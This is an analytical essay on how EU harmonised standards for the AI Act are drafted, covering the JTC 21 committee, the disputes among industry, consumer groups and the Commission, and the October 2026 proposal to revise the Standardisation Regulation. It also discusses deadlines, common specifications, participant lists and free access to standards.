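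In a report covering 2016 to 2020, the Commission found that only 28% of its consultants' assessments of harmonised standards were positive. ANEC and BEUC infer that most drafts did not comply with EU law. DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, complains that consultants apply subjective criteria, such as whether a standard "sufficiently" covers a requirement. The percentage alone cannot show who is right. For AI standards, however, such criteria are hard to avoid because the Act's own wording is just as general.

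Experts are volunteers whose employers usually pay for their time and travel, so companies could send fewer of them if officials kept overruling the results. The concern is reasonable, but there is little evidence of this in JTC 21 so far. The Commission says it has involved itself there much more than usual, yet more than 200 experts had registered by January 2025.

Industry also worries that Europe will move away from the international standards bodies, on which it relies heavily. According to ANEC and BEUC, about 70% of CENELEC's harmonised standards in 2023 were identical to IEC texts or based on them. DIGITALEUROPE says that European changes to such texts add costs, slow adoption and create trade barriers, which puts European firms at a disadvantage.

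### Fifty interviews with standards experts

Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* provides some independent evidence on these claims. The two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 AI standards experts about whether international standards could make large language models fairer. They deliberately included people who write standards in the established bodies, people who work for rival industry groups, and people in companies and governments who use the standards. They thought this mix was necessary because standards writers have an interest in the outcome. One interviewee said that to some of these writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

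The interviews support part of industry's case. The experts credited ISO, IEC and ITU with strong reputations, robust procedures, broad international representation and a record of producing standards that matter in practice. But they also saw problems with who takes part, questions that involve values, and the speed and complexity of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi concluded that these bodies should handle well-established issues and leave detailed specifications at the technical frontier to newer, faster institutions that work with them.

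The study concerns international bodies rather than JTC 21, and the researchers do not present fairness in language models as representative of all AI standards. One of its main findings is that few organisations adopt international AI standards because they have little incentive to. This applies much less in the EU, where following a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity. The study makes it difficult to argue that good procedures are enough, but it does not show that the Commission would handle values better.

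Roberts and Ziosi also weaken the argument about split markets. They point out that different companies' AI systems, unlike railways, need relatively little technical compatibility. A European AI standard that departs from ISO's would leave most products working as before, and the main burden would be a second set of documents and tests. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to use international standards but allow exceptions where these would not achieve a legitimate policy goal. The Commission can fairly claim that exception for ISO/IEC 42001. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO and IEC's definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

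### What counts as bias in a hiring system

Article 10 of the AI Act shows why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, but does not define bias. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for procedures to do this, including for proxy discrimination, where a seemingly neutral detail such as a postcode stands in for ethnicity.

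Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable according to the employer's past decisions. A system picks 80% of the suitable people in each group and nobody else, so 40 men and 24 women get interviews. The system is fair by one common measure, because a suitable woman has the same chance as a suitable man, but biased by another, because 40% of the men get an interview and only 24% of the women do. Giving 32 interviews to each group would remove that gap, but a suitable man would then have a worse chance than a suitable woman. If the employer's past decisions were unfair to women, the figure of 30 is wrong and neither measure can be trusted.

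Engineers can define both measures, say how much data each needs and specify how to record the results, but they cannot work out from the data which gap the law should forbid or how large a gap is acceptable. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue that the standards bodies face a dilemma. They can settle such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek a consensus that may not exist among people whose interests conflict. When Davis and Schmidt wrote, CEN and CENELEC had approved two AI documents on data quality and unwanted bias. Neither was a full standard, and according to Davis and Schmidt neither addressed the nature of bias directly.

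JTC 21 could avoid the choice by writing a standard about process that requires each provider to pick a measure, justify it and keep records. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee at the time of the Observatory's study, said that standards tend to take this form and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Industry could fairly call such a document technical, but the company selling the hiring system would then decide what counts as bias.

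## The 2026 proposal and the points on which the parties disagree

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the whole Standardisation Regulation. The European Parliament and the Council must now examine the proposal and can change any part of it. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2012 regulation still applies, including its 2022 amendment on voting. JTC 21's current request runs out in February 2027, and the EU often needs well over a year to pass such a law, so the new rules will probably come too late for most of the AI standards now in progress. They would affect revised versions and future requests.

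### From the evaluation to the proposal

The evaluation the Commission promised in 2022 came out in mid-2025 and highlighted the slow pace of the work, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The Commission also put delays in standard-setting on its "Terrible Ten" list of barriers to the single market. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, Adach (2026) argues in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the 2012 law largely worked but has several growing problems, including doubt about the legal status of harmonised standards and a poor fit with fast-moving software.

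The Commission consulted the public from 24 September to 17 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert). It planned to present the revision as part of a European Product Act, together with new rules on market surveillance and a new version of the New Legislative Framework, the common model for EU product laws. In March 2026 it still planned a single act covering all three, according to a hearing summary by the EU advisory committee EESC (2026). CEN and CENELEC wanted two acts, and in May a group of member states also asked the Commission to keep standardisation separate. The October proposal is a separate regulation, as they had asked. The rest of the Product Act still matters for AI, because the AI Act takes much of its conformity system from the New Legislative Framework.

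The Commission's announcement, which appears in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), lists batteries, construction products and cybersecurity among the sectors that need standards, but does not mention AI. As in 2022, the effect on AI would come from the general rules.

### Six years or four

The Commission proposes "clearer" deadlines for the standards it requests, which is weaker than "binding", and every request already contains a deadline. It would also let companies use interim deliverables, which are provisional texts that support conformity while the full standard is still in progress. The Commission estimates that these changes, together with more use of outside specifications and organisations, would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini,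 2026) reports a headline saving of €300 million a year.

The parties agree that six years is too long but disagree about who takes up the time. CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* breaks down the 2024 average by stage, using the Commission's figures for the first and last stages and the two organisations' own figures for drafting.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Average time |
|---|---|---|
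| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
| Drafting a European text | CEN and CENELEC, with checks by the Commission's consultants | 3.1 years |
| Drafting from an ISO or IEC text | CEN and CENELEC, with the same checks | 4.4 years |
| Submitting the finished standard | CEN and CENELEC | 0.3 years |
| Citing it in the Official Journal | Commission | 0.9 years |

CEN and CENELEC say they account for about half of the total time. In the table, their share is higher, at 57% for a European text and 64% for one based on international work. Their claim holds only if checks by the Commission's consultants count as the Commission's time. Standards that do not go through those checks took 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft, and CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference to the extra procedure. Some of it surely is due to that, but people also have more to disagree about when a standard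 supports a law, so the comparison probably overstates the delay the checks cause.

The figures are more awkward for the Commission, which needs to save about two years when its own two stages take 2.6. A deadline for the drafters does not shorten the 1.7 years before they receive a request. The Commission has started to shorten the other stage, citation, which fell to an average of 0.7 years in 2026.

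### What the AI standards show about deadlines

The first AI request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025, and they missed that deadline for every standard. The second request in effect moved the deadline to August 2026, which they met about seven weeks early for EN 18286. In mid-July 2026, the other nine areas in the request still had no standard.

EN 18286 took 3.1 years from the first request to adoption, the average for drafting a European text. Citation then took only three months. If the Commission spent the usual 1.7 years preparing the request, the whole process took just over five years. The quickest AI standard was therefore faster than average, almost entirely because of the short citation stage, but it would still have missed the four-year target.

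A clearer deadline probably would not have helped. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources blamed more than a year of the delay on the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, and the Commission had requested standards before the AI Act had a final text. By contrast, the Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, in February 2025, after that law was final. Under the existing rules, the first standard came out 21 months later, on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission. One standard is weak evidence, and cybersecurity experts had more existing material to work from, but requesting standards after the law was final probably helped.

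The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the AI standards were late. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the new starting date to the availability of standards and other support, with a final date in case these were not ready in time. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

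Fixed dates let companies plan, but they also make companies bear the risk that standards arrive late. If the standard on human oversight appears in September 2027, the provider of a hiring system will have less than three months to apply it before the rules take effect, unless the legislators intervene again.

An interim deliverable could fill such a gap. If the Commission had accepted the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, companies could have worked with it for almost a year before the final standard gained legal effect. But the draft then failed its enquiry vote, so companies that had built their procedures around it would have had to redo some of them. Interim texts are safest on subjects where the experts already agree, and JTC 21 is probably not late on those.

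Knowing whether an organisation that misses a deadline faces any consequences, and whether an interim deliverable gives the full presumption of conformity or only counts as evidence in the company's favour, would settle most of this argument. If an interim deliverable gives the full presumption, JTC 21 could publish its more mature drafts early, and the Commission would have to check each text twice.

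### Requests to other organisations

Under the 2012 law, the Commission can send requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The proposal would let it send them to other "designated" standards organisations as well. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from the Greek open-technologies organisation, describes the end of this monopoly as perhaps the proposal's most important change. The Commission's announcement says more cautiously that other organisations could contribute to technical work where a need is urgent or highly specialised.

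Supporters point out that much of the IT industry already relies on standards from organisations without official European status. One is IEEE, the engineers' association that develops the main Wi-Fi standards. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ expects the change to reduce delays and involve the right experts from the start.

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but say that several parts of the proposal could weaken the system it is meant to improve. In a statement carried in Italian by Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), they say Europe needs a stronger system that is "not fragmented". They have an obvious interest in keeping the monopoly, but earlier in 2026 they proposed a "Standardization Hub" through which they would fit good specifications from elsewhere into the European collection. Both sides would therefore use outside texts, but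 they disagree about who should choose them.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 strategy, in which the Commission complained about foreign-led consortia and corporate votes in ETSI. The 2022 amendment reserved the key votes for national standards bodies, which have no such privilege in an organisation like IEEE. If the Commission can send a request there without a similar safeguard, it will have reopened the gap it closed in 2022 and probably widened it.

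Whether CEN and CENELEC's warning is justified will therefore depend on the conditions for designation, especially who votes on the final text and whether the Commission must first show that the three recognised organisations cannot do the job.

JTC 21 would keep the request it has already accepted, but it could face competition for the next one. That request would most likely cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, for which the AI Act also allows harmonised standards. The methods for testing these models change quickly, and many of the experts work in AI companies and research institutes that have little to do with national standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi's interviews support giving such frontier subjects to newer institutions. They offer less support for doing the same with human oversight or bias, where people disagree mostly about values and a more specialised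 organisation would have no better claim to decide.

The proposal would also create a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation inside the Commission to manage relations with all these organisations. The centre would be a new version of the hub planned in 2022. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ likes the idea but wants more detail on how the Commission would make the appointments.

### Three sets of rules on common specifications

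The Commission describes common specifications as a "targeted fallback". Almost everyone in the debate accepts them in principle, but people disagree about how easily the Commission should be able to use them. EU law may soon contain at least three different rules on this.

| Rules | What they cover | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Article 41 of the AI Act | AI systems and models under the Act | In force |
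| Omnibus IV | Seven regulations, including those on machinery, batteries and ecodesign | Provisional agreement in May 2026 |
| 2026 proposal | The standardisation system in general | Before Parliament and the Council |

Omnibus IV is a package of laws meant to simplify EU rules for business. Its part on common specifications would amend seven regulations, but not the AI Act, as the title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows. The provisional agreement appears in the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026). The agreement's procedure for common specifications differs from the one in the October proposal, and ΕΕΛΛΑΚ warns that this mismatch could split the system further.

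Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, had anticipated this. Its *Common Specifications* recommended coordinating the package with the revision and using common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases. It also asked for safeguards to make the drafting open and legitimate. These are sensible, because a specification that officials write in private would invite the same complaints that civil society makes about JTC 21. Yeung and Shaw attach the same condition to their proposal.

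For AI, the Commission may not need new powers. A missed deadline is one of the triggers in Article 41, and the deadline in the 2025 request has passed. In any area that still has no standard, the remaining tests, on expected citations and technical difficulty, are not trivial, but they are not very hard to meet. If the Commission still has no plans to use the power, it may lack the staff to write the specifications or prefer to wait for JTC 21.

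An unamended proposal would therefore change little for JTC 21 on this point, provided that Article 41 continues to govern AI. Lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one, but with three procedures available, the legislators would do better to state in the text which one applies to AI. A single list of conditions for all product laws, including the AI Act, would be the quickest way to end the wider dispute.

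### Lists of participants and the place of small firms

The proposal would require standards organisations to publish a list of all interested parties involved in developing each standard. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that the same duty would apply to any newly designated organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory had to search LinkedIn to find out who was involved in JTC 21. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman was still asking the Commission to press for more openness.

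How much the lists reveal depends on what counts as an interested party. If an entry has to name only "DIN" or "Danish Standards", outsiders will learn almost nothing. If it has to name the expert's employer, anyone could check whether companies hold a majority, and the competing counts from the Observatory and the Commission would no longer matter much. Consultants would remain a problem unless they also had to name their clients. Listing employers would probably make a more visible difference to JTC 21 than any other change in the proposal, and it would cost very little.

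The Commission also wants stronger duties on European and national standardisation organisations to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate effectively. The current law already encourages this, with modest results. DIHK (2025), the association of German chambers of commerce, says expertise and funding remain obstacles for those who want to take part. Imposing a duty on DIN or its French counterpart does not pay for a consumer group's expert to spend two years in a working group. Funding and attendance records would be better evidence of success than the wording of the duty.

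SMEunited, the European association of small firms, argues in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce these firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. Firms also use standards to make their products compatible and to sell in new markets, and many of these standards are unrelated to any Commission request. On 3 December, SMEunited, Small Business Standards and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation (their paper is presented in Peixoto, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

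The objection is weaker for AI, because JTC 21's most urgent work all supports legislation anyway. Small AI firms have more to gain from being able to read the resulting standards for free.

### The Public.Resource.Org judgment and free access

In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused to release them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

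On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions in case C-588/21 P. Building on *James Elliott*, the Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure even if it hurt someone's commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright at all, which left the standards bodies with an argument for later cases.

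The judgment concerned four documents that someone had requested. The Commission now proposes to go further by creating repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law without having to request them. This would save a company with five employees a small but irritating expense. Journalists, trade unions and job applicants would gain more, since they seldom have a reason to buy a standard but may want to know what EN 18286 requires of an employer's software supplier.

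National standards bodies would bear most of the loss, because they sell the standards and use the income to run committees and pay for the European organisations. The Danish body, for instance, has to finance a secretariat for JTC 21. If sales fall and nothing replaces the income, the bodies could raise their participation fees, which would shut out the groups that the Commission wants to bring in. The Council of the EU's *CEN-CENELEC role in the ESS after the Revision of 1025/2012* (2025) records an October 2025 presentation in which CEN and CENELEC raised their concerns about access to standards with national officials.

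The severity of the loss would depend on how much of the bodies' income comes from harmonised standards rather than the many others they sell, and on the format of access. A repository that allowed reading on screen but not copying would leave them something to sell, because large companies want files that they can search, share and build into their own systems. Legislators would learn more from a few national bodies' audited sales figures than from more position papers, and would see how much public money they need to find.

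International texts raise a separate problem, since ISO and IEC also depend partly on sales and may not want their work in a free European repository. This affects ISO/IEC 24970, the planned standard on logging, but not EN 18286, because JTC 21 wrote that text itself. If ISO and IEC refused, JTC 21 would have to start again on a European replacement, which would take time. For later standards the delay might be smaller than industry fears, given that in 2024 harmonised standards based on international texts took more than a year longer to draft than European ones.
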